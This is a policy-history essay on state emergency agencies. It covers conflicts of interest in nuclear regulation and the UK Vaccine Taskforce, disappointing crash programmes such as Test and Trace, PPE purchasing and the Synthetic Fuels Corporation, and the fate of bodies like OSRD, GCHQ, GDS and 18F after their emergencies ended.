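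Abe Fortas, the second most senior official in Ickes's department, resigned as vice-president of the government's Petroleum Reserves Corporation because he believed Davies was bypassing him. After the war, *Robert Engler's New Republic article that led to the politics of oil* described a "private government of oil" interwoven with the public one. Engler met officials who sincerely wanted the nation to own its offshore oil, but rarely anyone willing to confront the industry's power as a whole. He was a critic writing for a magazine, and his impressions do not prove capture, but they illustrate how officials can oppose companies on one policy while accepting their general view of the problem.

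When Davies returned from his government job, Standard Oil of California gave him only a minor vice presidency, and he resigned. His case weakens the assumption that borrowed executives can count on a reward from their companies, although it might also have discouraged others from taking similar jobs.

### Promoting and policing nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission a conflict of interest. It allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations and required the commission both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation, while it continued to make weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. Both were historians at the agency that later took over the commission's safety work.

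The commission worked closely with the companies it regulated. General Electric, its contractor at Hanford, became one of the two leading sellers of power reactors. The commission offered companies research in its laboratories and seven years' use of nuclear fuel without charge. Its leaders also worried about discouraging investment. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

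A company that wanted to build a reactor submitted its own safety analysis. The commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, both reviewed it. The commissioners then decided whether to issue a construction permit. They could issue one before the company had answered every safety question, because it would need a second licence to operate the reactor.

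This system soon failed an important test. In January 1956, a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

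In June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, trying to persuade Congress that industry was making progress, said he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the commission had not yet granted the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray revealed the advisers' doubts. The commission refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and would show it only in confidence to the congressional committee that oversaw its work. On 2 August it approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that it would not ordinarily approve a permit without better assurance of safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

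The advisers gave an independent opinion, and the commissioners overruled it to keep the programme moving. Ten years later the reactor partially melted down, but the accident did not harm the public.

Congress considered splitting the commission after this dispute. The congressional committee's staff advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. The shortage of experts outside the industry and the commission therefore helped preserve the commission's conflict of interest as both promoter and regulator. Instead, a 1957 law gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on reactor applications public and required a public hearing on each application. The commission disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same law provided $500 million of government insurance against a reactor accident. Some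 companies had threatened to stop building reactors without that insurance.

In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran its other programmes, to a director who reported to the commissioners. But the same commissioners still made the final decisions, and the staff could not keep up with the industry. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50 per cent and their caseload by about 600 per cent. Companies were now ordering reactors four or five times as powerful as any they had run.

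### The emergency cooling tests

A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt unless an emergency system flooded the core in time. The advisory committee warned of this danger in the larger reactors, and in 1967 a task force confirmed that molten fuel might break through the building meant to contain it. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had barely tested.

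The commission was planning a test reactor in Idaho but diverted some of the reactor's funding to the fast breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers there ran preliminary experiments on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

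Walker and Wellock caution that the model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the results did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. They did cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such an accident. The commission tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld information from its congressional overseers. It was under pressure to license reactors faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

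In June 1971 the commission issued temporary safety rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. When news of the tests spread, critics demanded a halt to licensing, and scientists in the commission's own laboratories shared some of their doubts. Public hearings took 135 days and produced small but important changes to the rules. The commission's staff had taken the test results seriously, but its secrecy made it appear to be protecting the industry.

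A federal court added to the damage that July by ruling that the commission had made "a mockery" of a new environmental protection law. By October, critics were comparing the commission to a fox guarding a henhouse. That month James Schlesinger, who had become chairman that summer, told companies not to expect the commission to fight their political and commercial battles.

### What the split of 1974 changed

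By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the two duties, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics wanted a stricter regulator, while Nixon, facing the energy crisis, hoped a new agency would license reactors faster. President Ford signed the separation into law on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975 the NRC took over regulation and a separate agency took over energy research (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

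The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, because the NRC had the final word on safety and nobody inside it had the job of promoting reactors. The NRC (2014) claims that the split "led the way in ensuring credible oversight", though the agency is praising its own founding.

Even after the split, the NRC shared the industry's assumption that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely start with a break in a large pipe. But on 28 March 1979 a small valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of emergency water, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other power stations, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on.

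After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study data from working reactors and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. These measures made it less dependent on the companies for data, which the split alone could not have done.

### The Vaccine Taskforce's register

By December 2020, 38 of the roughly 200 people in the Vaccine Taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest, according to the National Audit Office. The business department told the auditors that its personnel staff and the Taskforce's programme office shared a register of conflicts every week.

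The steering group had close links to industry. One member, Steve Bates, was chief executive of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body for biotechnology companies. The team that examined vaccines included Giovanni Della Cioppa, who had run clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GSK. Clive Dix, the deputy chair, had run two companies that Bingham's investment firm had backed.

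Bingham had also known Vallance since 2006, when he worked at GSK. GSK later helped to start a dementia fund that her firm managed, and Vallance sat on the fund's scientific board. The Taskforce later reached an outline deal for a vaccine that GSK was developing with Sanofi. These ties show how small the pool of suitable people was, and how hard it would have been to recruit a team without them. Neither the ties nor the deal shows that anyone favoured GSK, and ministers had to approve any large contract.

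In her witness statement to the Covid-19 inquiry, Bingham describes the checks on her own interests. An official at the health department examined her activities and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She left the board of one company and an Oxford University advisory board, but remained a managing partner of her firm, SV Health Investors. The main restrictions applied to the firm's money:

- None of its funds could invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she chaired the Taskforce.
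- An investment trust that it managed stopped buying and selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left.

During the pause, the trust could not keep its holdings in balance with the market, because vaccine companies made up a substantial part of the share index it followed. Its investors bore the resulting risk, although they had no part in her appointment.

Bingham's personal connections raised a separate concern because the government had chosen her without open competition. She had been at university with Boris Johnson, and her husband was a Treasury minister. She told the inquiry that she and Johnson were not very close, that she had no political ambitions and that the conflict checks were "thorough and impressive". Those checks could deal with her investments but could not show that she would have won an open competition, though the Taskforce's results suggest that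 she was well qualified.

### How well the safeguards worked

Disclosure works best when people outside the agency can use the information. Once the Atomic Energy Commission had to publish its advisers' reports on new reactors, it could no longer hide their doubts about an application, as it had in 1956. But the rule did not cover laboratory results, and in 1971 the commission withheld the results of its Idaho tests. The Vaccine Taskforce's register let managers see what interests people held. The figure of 38 shows that people declared their conflicts, but it is not evidence that the declarations changed any decision.

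Giving up an investment or a company salary removes a direct financial motive, but the terms on which an executive leaves can create another. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, a Senate committee asked a former oil executive nominated to a senior energy post whether the way he had left his company created a conflict. Bingham's restrictions were stricter than the rules for dollar-a-year men, whose companies kept paying them, but neither arrangement could remove the friendships and habits of thought that executives brought from their industry.

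Research on officials' later careers suggests that their next employer strongly affects how they do their jobs. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who moved to private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively than their colleagues, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Law firms valued the lawyers' expertise in enforcement, whereas the firms that hired examiners benefited directly from their lenient decisions. Executives on secondment are more like the patent examiners, since they usually know which company they will return to.

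Recusal, when someone with a conflict stands aside from a decision, is harder to assess. In a small team, it may exclude the person who best understands the question. The Taskforce's 38 declarations do not show how often anyone stood aside, so they are not evidence that recusal worked.

A state can use rival advisers to challenge an industry's assumptions without excluding the industry's experts. In February 1942 Nelson set up a Planning Committee in the War Production Board to look for bottlenecks and better ways to make weapons. The War Production Board (1946) later called this one of his major organisational changes. He appointed Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old government economist whom Time's *Nelson’s Brain Boys* described as an "all-out expansionist". This gave Nelson an adviser without a company's interests on one of the questions that had worried Truman. The nuclear advisory committee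 is clearer evidence that such advisers can help, because it identified the risks of both the Detroit breeder and the larger reactors, but its weakness was that the commissioners could ignore it.

In-house testing produced the most convincing challenge to the industry's view. The Idaho researchers did not have to rely on a manufacturer's calculations, and their results surprised both the companies and the regulators. But the commission controlled the researchers' budget and could delay publication. An agency that tests a technology gains much more independence if its testers have secure funding and the right to publish.

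## Crash programmes that disappointed

Most people know of Bletchley Park, OSRD and NASA because they succeeded, and people looking for lessons usually start with such bodies. These bodies had forceful leaders, political support, plenty of money and freedom from ordinary rules, but failed programmes may have had the same advantages. Because of this selection problem, we can learn little from a feature that every success shares unless we know how many failures also had it.

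Suppose half of all crash programmes succeed, and every success had a leader from outside the civil service. A new programme with an outside leader then has an 83 per cent chance of success if one failure in five also had such a leader, but only a 56 per cent chance if four in five did. We cannot know which figure is right by studying only the successes.

This section uses three disappointing programmes as a rough check: the British test and trace service of 2020, British purchasing of protective equipment in the same year, and the United States Synthetic Fuels Corporation of the 1980s. None failed completely, but each fell well short of its aims or wasted much of its money.

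### NHS Test and Trace

A test and trace system finds infected people, identifies those they have recently met and asks both groups to stay at home. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the Covid-19 inquiry's findings on purchasing, records that on 18 March 2020 a senior Oxford scientist told a health department meeting that Britain could process only 2,000 to 3,000 Covid-19 tests a day. The department wanted 100,000 a day. It set up a national testing programme that month, added contact tracing and renamed it NHS Test and Trace on 28 May.

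On paper, England's test and trace service resembled the Vaccine Taskforce. Ministers chose its chair, Dido Harding, without an open competition. She had run the telecommunications company TalkTalk and already chaired a health service regulator. Emergency rules let officials award contracts without inviting bids. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) gives a first-year budget of £22.2 billion, of which the service spent £13.5 billion. The service awarded 964 contracts worth £14.1 billion.

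The money bought a great many tests. The *Boardman Review of Government Procurement in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that testing capacity reached 750,000 a day. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the service carried out 102 million tests outside hospitals, 69 million of them with rapid kits.

Tracing went less well. By 4 November 2020 the service had reached 630,000 of the 850,000 people who had tested positive, or 74 per cent, according to ICAEW's *Test and trace in England falls short despite £22bn budget* (2020). It had traced 66 per cent of close contacts, below the 80 per cent needed for tracing to be effective. Tracers usually had to reach an infected person to learn whom that person had met. If the people they missed had as many contacts as the others, the service reached about half (0.74 × 0.66) of the contacts of everyone who tested positive. It could not trace contacts through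 infected people who never took a test.

Speed was another weakness. The National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* found in December 2020 that too few people received their results within 24 hours. By June 2021 the service was faster for in-person tests at its sites, but these were a minority of tests. It also still had no target for how quickly to reach some people's contacts.

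The service also relied heavily on consultants. Its managers had assured MPs that the number would "reduce markedly", but *NHS Test and Trace still 'heavily reliant' on consultants, NAO says* (Dunton, 2021) reported that it rose from 2,164 in December 2020 to 2,239 in April 2021. Consultants then made up 45 per cent of the central staff. About 40 per cent of the Vaccine Taskforce's staff also came from outside the civil service, so the proportion of outsiders cannot explain why the Taskforce did better. The outsiders' knowledge of the task may matter more.

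Local councils already employed people with experience of tracing infections, but the government built a new national service instead of starting with them. Hallett criticises this choice in her report on testing, which the inquiry published in November 2026 (LBC, *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*). She also found that ministers did not know what testing capacity public and private laboratories already had. Councils later joined in and improved the service, but in June 2021 they still struggled to get timely data on local outbreaks (Acton, 2021, *Councils need more data for test and trace, says watchdog*).

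The official verdicts differ. In March 2021 the Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that the service had reduced infections enough to justify its cost. That October it concluded that the service had not achieved its main objective of helping to break chains of transmission and let people return to a more normal life. Hallett, however, called the system "extremely effective" once ministers had established it, and directed much of her criticism at the months before.

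The two verdicts are partly about different things. The committee asked what the public got for its money, while Hallett compared the later system with the almost complete lack of one in early 2020. Neither had good data on how many infections the service prevented. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, De Souza (2026) agrees with Hallett that data collection and evaluation fell short, and says local public health teams found it very hard to monitor what worked. There is therefore strong evidence that the service expanded testing, but weak evidence on how much this slowed the virus.

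### Buying protective equipment

Britain entered the pandemic with a national stockpile of personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns and gloves for health workers, but much of it had expired. The main buyer in England was Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, a company owned by the health department. It divided its purchasing among 11 sets of subcontractors, each responsible for one category of product.

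This arrangement kept prices down in normal times, but the company had few direct relationships with manufacturers. It regularly supplied only about half of England's 226 hospital trusts. When the pandemic began, the rest turned to it as well, and demand for hand gel rose by about 4,500 per cent. Some local health service staff were so short of gowns that they ordered them from Amazon with their own credit cards.

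In March 2020 the department created a PPE Cell of officials and soldiers to buy alongside the company. Andy Wood, who led one of its buying teams, told the inquiry that his instructions on 21 March were to buy as much as possible "because people were dying". He compared the work to building an aeroplane while flying it. His buyers could not easily find out how much equipment hospitals had or how fast they were using it, so they had no sound way to decide when to stop.

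Ministers made the buyers' work harder by appealing publicly for offers of help. The Irish Examiner's *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds* reports that officials received 25,000 offers of PPE in 15 weeks, sometimes 300 in a day. The officials had no effective way of sorting these offers. Under pressure from ministers, they set up a High Priority Lane, also called the VIP lane, for offers that politicians, health service leaders and others had referred.

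Hallett accepts that the source of an offer can matter, because an established manufacturer is more credible than someone offering to knit equipment at home. But a politician's referral is poor evidence that a supplier can deliver. She found that some suppliers in the lane received favourable treatment, although she identified no cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts. That finding is incomplete for now because a criminal investigation has delayed publication of her chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE and wasted*, 2026).

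Boardman, a lawyer who reviewed pandemic purchasing for the government, saw no evidence that officials awarded any contract because of favouritism. He relied mainly on interviews with people who had run the programmes and noted that their records were incomplete. Hallett's inquiry examined more than 250 witness statements and about 59,000 documents, so her finding of favourable treatment carries more weight.

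The buyers eventually obtained over 32 billion items of PPE. The UK's four governments spent about £14.9 billion on it, of which almost £10 billion was wasted. Even good buyers would have wasted some money, because prices were rising daily and buying too much was safer than leaving nurses without masks. But Hallett concludes that better plans, more trained buyers and better data would have saved money and delivered equipment sooner.

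Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland offer a useful comparison, because each had a central buying body that dealt more directly with suppliers. All three bodies expanded without their governments having to step in. Dividing Hallett's spending figures by her population figures gives these amounts:

| Nation | PPE spending (£ million) | Population (million) | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
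| England | 13,800 | 56.5 | £244 |
| Northern Ireland | 419 | 1.8 | £233 |
| Wales | 385 | 3.0 | £128 |
| Scotland | 446 | 5.5 | £81 |

The experience of Scotland and Wales supports the idea that an established buying body helps in an emergency. But Northern Ireland spent almost as much per person as England, and high spending may reflect greater supply as well as waste. Hallett also points out that the smaller nations had a much easier task because they needed far less equipment.

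English buyers also had weak links with the people who would use what they bought. They had no adequate guide to the equipment, and health and care workers across the United Kingdom reported concerns about its quality and safety. English doctors could not choose which ventilator model they received, although unfamiliar machines can put patients at risk. In Scotland, clinicians assessed the ventilators on offer and accepted a small number from brands their colleagues already knew.

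### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The third case had a much clearer goal. After the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut oil supplies and raised prices, Congress wanted the United States to make fuel from its own coal and oil shale, a rock that releases oil when heated. The Energy Security Act of 1980 created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and set a national target of producing the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992.

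The Act provided for up to $20 billion at first and as much as $68 billion later. It let the corporation set pay outside the civil service scales. Edward Noble, a businessman from an Oklahoma oil family, became chairman in 1981. The corporation was meant to support private plants, mainly through loan and price guarantees, and to build its own only as a last resort.

A price guarantee protected a fuel producer against low oil prices. Union Oil, for example, had a federal guarantee of $42.50 a barrel, before adjustment for inflation, for shale oil from Parachute Creek in Colorado. If the market price was $30, the government would pay the company the other $12.50. The company still had to build a working plant, because the government paid only for fuel the plant produced. Taxpayers therefore did not pay for idle plants, but the subsidy per barrel grew as oil became cheaper.

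The average price of imported crude fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to about $27 in 1985. Exxon abandoned a huge shale project in Colorado in May 1982, and other companies lost interest. The corporation supported only a few plants. One of them, Cool Water in California, successfully made gas from coal and used it to generate electricity. Union Oil designed its Parachute Creek plant to produce about 10,000 barrels a day, only 2 per cent of the 1987 target. Technical faults kept the plant from shipping any oil until after the corporation had closed.

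The corporation had political problems too. The Reagan administration disliked energy subsidies, several of the corporation's leaders faced accusations of conflicts of interest, and vacancies left its board unable to make decisions in 1984. Congress took back most of the corporation's remaining money in December 1985, and the corporation closed in April 1986.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed mainly because oil became cheaper, and by then closing it was sensible. If oil prices had doubled instead, it might now be regarded as a success. But Congress had also made the corporation vulnerable by setting a target in barrels without saying how much those barrels were worth. NASA could pursue the Moon landing almost regardless of price because the government was its only customer, whereas refineries had no reason to pay extra for synthetic fuel when they could buy ordinary oil.

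### What the failures had and lacked

The table compares the three programmes. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially those on staff.

| Feature | Test and Trace | PPE purchasing in England | Synthetic Fuels Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from normal rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader from business | Yes | Mostly officials and soldiers | Yes |
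| Narrow, measurable goal | For tests, but not for reducing infections | No | Yes |
| Inherited base | Available, but little used at first | Yes, but unsuited to an emergency | Little; the country had no commercial industry to expand |
| Staff able to judge suppliers | Heavily dependent on consultants | Too few | Uncertain |
| Links to users | Weak with councils | Weak with hospitals and care homes | Weak; buyers had a cheaper alternative |

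All three programmes had ample money and unusual freedom, so these advantages do not guarantee success, though they may still be necessary. Test and Trace could hardly have expanded so fast on an ordinary budget, and Boardman thought that appointing outside leaders had helped. He recommended pairing each leader with a senior civil servant, as the government had done at the Vaccine Taskforce.

These cases differ from the successes more clearly in their inherited base and links to users than in their goals. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation disappointed despite having a narrow, measurable target. Boardman argues that expanding an existing solution reduces risk, citing the vaccine programme. English PPE purchasing shows that the existing organisation also has to suit the new task.

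Three failures are too few to test any of this properly. Suppose we compare them with three successes and find a feature that all the successes had and all the failures lacked. There are 20 ways to choose three programmes out of six, so a feature that three of them had by chance would match the successes one time in 20. If we checked four unrelated features of this kind, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The real risk is higher, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows which programmes succeeded.

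Whether a programme counts as a success or a failure can also depend on when it is judged and which of its projects are considered. HealthCare.gov was a notorious failure in October 2013 but was working well by December, with many of the same contractors. The Government Digital Service produced the successful GOV.UK as well as the disappointing Verify.

The tasks differed as well. The Vaccine Taskforce needed a handful of good contracts, whereas the PPE buyers had to supply more than 58,000 places and Test and Trace needed millions of people to stay at home, including some who could not afford to miss work. It would be fairer to compare bodies that did the same job at the same time. The four British PPE buyers come closest to this, but England's had to serve ten times as many people as Scotland's.

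## What happened to the capacity after the emergency

When an emergency ends, the government loses its most pressing reason to keep the agency it set up. It can close the agency, absorb it into a permanent organisation, reduce its powers, or give it a different purpose. Closing an agency does not always destroy its expertise, because other organisations may use its methods for decades. An agency can also formally continue to exist after losing the people who made it useful.

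### OSRD's contracts outlive it

The Bureau of the Budget was considering how to wind up OSRD in August 1944, a year before the war ended. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994) reports that about a quarter of OSRD's programme had moved to the armed forces by the start of 1946, two thirds of that to the Navy. In November 1947 OSRD still had 14 staff and 260 contracts that it could not close because of unsettled patents. Officials drafted an order to end the agency on 31 December, when the lease on its headquarters ran out.

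It was harder to transfer scientists than contracts. In June 1945 Lee DuBridge, who ran the radar laboratory at MIT, asked for more time before it closed. He warned that closing it suddenly would release about 500 men under thirty, whom the Army might draft just when the country needed scientists.

After the war, the armed forces kept using OSRD's research contract, and the Atomic Energy Commission relied on contractors too. But the National Institutes of Health largely returned to grants for medical research. Public Health Service officials had always preferred grants, and had fought Bush for control of medical research during the war. Under a grant, the scientist rather than the government chooses the problem, and is not obliged to produce a result.

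Bush had wanted one authority to oversee all military research. In December 1945 he warned that it would be a catastrophe if weapons research became "an uncoordinated scramble between services". Owens argues that OSRD's design helped cause the loss of civilian oversight that Bush regretted. OSRD managed research from Washington but left the work to universities and companies, so it could use their staff and laboratories immediately. By 1945 hundreds of institutions knew how to work for the government, and any agency could copy OSRD's contract. Agencies then made many more arrangements with private institutions, and no one controlled the whole system.

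Other explanations fit the same facts. Historians such as Roger Geiger and Rebecca Lowen trace the post-war partnership back to what universities and companies were doing before 1940, which suggests that it might have grown without OSRD. The Cold War also brought far more money than Bush had expected. The Budget Bureau attributed OSRD's success largely to its independence, so closing OSRD, the one independent civilian agency, may have harmed oversight more than the contracts did. Owens's argument is most convincing about why oversight was hard to restore. Once the Navy had its own contractors, it had little reason to accept a new supervisor.

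### Bletchley Park becomes GCHQ

Bletchley Park's organisation continued its work after the war, although it lost most of its staff. The armed services had lent it more than 60 per cent of its staff, who left as the services demobilised. In 1946 the organisation moved to Eastcote, on the edge of London, taking two of the ten Colossus machines with it, and became known as the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ).

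Turing and Welchman left, but enough experienced people stayed to train others. Travis remained in charge until 1952. Hugh Alexander, the chess player who had led the attack on naval Enigma, headed GCHQ's codebreakers for about two decades. Bill Bonsall, the linguist who had joined in January 1940, became director of GCHQ in 1973.

GCHQ's work was still in demand after the war because ministers and commanders wanted to read Soviet communications, as they had German ones. In March 1946 Britain and the United States also agreed to keep sharing intercepted messages, so cutting GCHQ too far would have damaged the alliance. GCHQ operated without a law of its own until Parliament passed one in 1994.

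### The Vaccine Taskforce divided

The Vaccine Taskforce's work also moved to permanent bodies, but it was split between two. In October 2022 the UK Health Security Agency, which had replaced Public Health England, took over the supply of Covid-19 vaccines. The Office for Life Sciences, a government unit that deals with drug and medical technology companies, took over much of the work on industry and manufacturing.

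Bingham complained that the government had lost the expertise her team had assembled. That expertise was at risk because much of it belonged to people on temporary postings. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the first team of civil servants had lacked close relationships with vaccine companies. When a specialist leaves, a department cannot keep their contacts the way it keeps a contract on file.

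The government, however, saw the Taskforce as "a temporary unit", as the science department put it in its submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. On that view, closing it was part of the plan, since a health agency can do the routine work of buying approved vaccines. In December 2022 the government also signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna, which agreed to make mRNA vaccines in Britain. This secured some manufacturing capacity, but it tied the country to one company and one type of vaccine, whereas the Taskforce had deliberately spread its purchases across four types.

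The sale of the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre to Catalent raised a similar problem. The centre's delays and its inability to make mRNA vaccines gave ministers a reasonable case for selling it. But Britain had paid for the site partly as insurance, and a private owner has no reason to keep a factory idle for the next pandemic. Draft recommendations in the exhibits of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry proposed a National Centre for Formulation and Delivery, which would combine the vaccine centre's expertise with that of two other organisations and work on vaccines that people could swallow, inhale through the nose or absorb through the skin.

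In April 2026 Hallett recommended a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and manufacture vaccines and drugs. She warned that the country must not allow the capability it had in 2019 and 2020 "to wither". Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reports that the government promised to respond "in due course".

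Such a panel could warn ministers that factories or contacts were disappearing. It could not negotiate a purchase, and ministers could ignore its advice, as the Atomic Energy Commission ignored its safety advisers in 1956. Hallett wants pandemic plans to provide for setting up specialist taskforces quickly, and does not propose a permanent version of the Taskforce. The panel would therefore keep watch between emergencies, and a new team would do the buying during one. That team would have to recruit its negotiators from scratch unless somebody kept a list of them.

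In July 2026, ministers set up an AI Taskforce under Vallance and said it would learn from the vaccine programme, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches*. The Vaccine Taskforce no longer existed, so they had to turn to someone who remembered how it had worked.

### The Government Digital Service changes hands

The Government Digital Service (GDS) lost its political support before it lost any formal power. Maude left the Cabinet Office after the general election of May 2015. Mike Bracken, the head of GDS, resigned that August, and several senior colleagues, including Tom Loosemore, soon followed. The Treasury promised GDS about £450 million over four years that November, so money was not the problem. But departments that had put up with GDS's demands under Maude now had less reason to comply.

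In 2021 ministers created a separate Central Digital and Data Office to set strategy and run the spending controls, and left GDS to build products. GDS could no longer both refuse a department's plans and build something better, a combination that had helped it in its early years.

In July 2024 ministers moved both teams, along with a unit that built AI tools for government, from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil Service World reported that ministers wanted the department to become the "digital centre of government". In January 2025 they merged all three into an expanded GDS, which reunited the staff who ran the controls with those who built services.

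The merged organisation had trouble finding a permanent leader. Joanna Davinson, the interim chief digital officer, left in September 2025 when her nine-month contract ended. Ministers had said they would recruit a permanent successor by open competition but abolished the post, according to Civil Service World's *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role*. The science department's most senior official was expected to oversee GDS along with his other duties.

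In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Responsibility for getting the public sector to use AI, previously held by one of GDS's directors general, went to the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a think tank, objected that the science department had only just recovered from its last reorganisation and that another would cause more uncertainty and loss of focus.

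One GDS leader's career shows how often the structure changed. According to the Government Digital Service, Christine Bellamy became director of GOV.UK in August 2022. She was then chief executive of GDS, the government's chief product officer and an interim director general, and in July 2026 she took up a second interim post at that level. She held these five jobs in less than four years, mostly doing related work.

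GDS has become a weaker check on departments, but its ability to build digital services has not obviously declined. By September 2026, more than 23 million people used GOV.UK One Login. Verify, the system it replaced, had only 3.6 million users in early 2019. GDS still calls itself the digital centre of government, although it is now part of a department that is also responsible for sport and broadcasting.

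### A new purpose for the US Digital Service, and the end of 18F

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order that renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after his Department of Government Efficiency, and moved it out of the White House budget office. The order also set up a temporary organisation inside the Service to pursue his programme of cuts, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Engineers who had joined to repair public websites now belonged to an organisation that helped plan redundancies and cancel contracts.

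Most of the staff left. *US federal agencies targeted by DOGE*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that the Digital Service had 230 employees in 2024 and 65 in February 2025, about a third of whom then resigned in protest. Some of the original team continued less prominent work on agencies' technology, and Nextgov's *DOGE no longer has 'centralized leadership' under White House tech team* puts the Service at about 50 employees after these departures. Most of the newcomers soon left too. GAO identified 206 people who had worked on the initiative from posts in the President's office, and at least 128 of them had left those posts by the end of January 2026.

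The temporary organisation expired on 4 July 2026, but the Service continued. By then it had partly returned to its old purpose. Chase Ausley, one of its directors, told FedScoop in April (*US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says*) that it had about 90 employees, was hiring people in mid-career and was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies". That headcount is about two fifths of the 2024 figure.

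Amy Gleason, who runs the Service, also works at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. In November 2026 she said the agency's health technology office did not have to build everything itself but needed enough technical ability to oversee the work, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. The agency lacked that ability in 2013, when its launch of HealthCare.gov failed.

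The General Services Administration (GSA) closed 18F in March 2025, and the office did not continue in another form. Shortly after 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March, Thomas Shedd, a GSA official, emailed 18F's staff that he considered the office "non-critical". Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported that around 90 people lost their jobs, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) put the figure at about 85. A year earlier, the GSA had celebrated 18F's tenth anniversary and its 455 projects for 34 agencies. Willison's *18f.org* quotes a statement in which the staff protested that they did exactly the work the efficiency programme was officially meant to promote.

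### What protected capacity

The table compares these bodies with NASA, which has kept its name and its main purpose since 1958.

| Body | Who could end it | Regular work after the emergency | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | The President | None; the armed forces took over weapons research | Its contracts and methods, in other agencies |
| Bletchley Park | The Prime Minister | Reading foreign communications | The organisation, much smaller, with some of its leaders |
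| Vaccine Taskforce | The Prime Minister | Buying approved Covid-19 vaccines | Two teams in permanent bodies |
| Government Digital Service | The Prime Minister | Running GOV.UK and other shared services | Its products, with less power over departments |
| US Digital Service | The President | Helping agencies with technology | A smaller service with many new staff |
| 18F | Its parent agency | Projects that agencies paid for | Very little |
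| NASA | Congress | Spaceflight and aeronautics | The whole agency |

**A permanent user** seems to have protected capacity best. Ministers wanted decrypts every day after 1945, and millions of people would notice if GOV.UK stopped working. The Vaccine Taskforce's work on supplying approved vaccines had a regular user and was easy to place in another organisation, but the rarer skill of choosing among unproven vaccines has no user until the next pandemic. 18F's clients could have objected to its closure, but each had hired it for particular projects and could manage without it.

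**A statute** makes a body harder to close because the legislature has to agree. An official at the US DOGE Service told GAO that its structure and powers came from executive orders, so one President could rewrite what another had set up. Trump also ordered agencies to start workforce cuts with offices whose work no law required, which put units like 18F at risk. But Congress can still close a body set up by statute, as it did when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. A body can also last for decades without a statute, as GCHQ did, at least while every government wants what it produces. In Britain a Prime Minister can rearrange departments without waiting for Parliament, and the science department lasted less than three and a half years.

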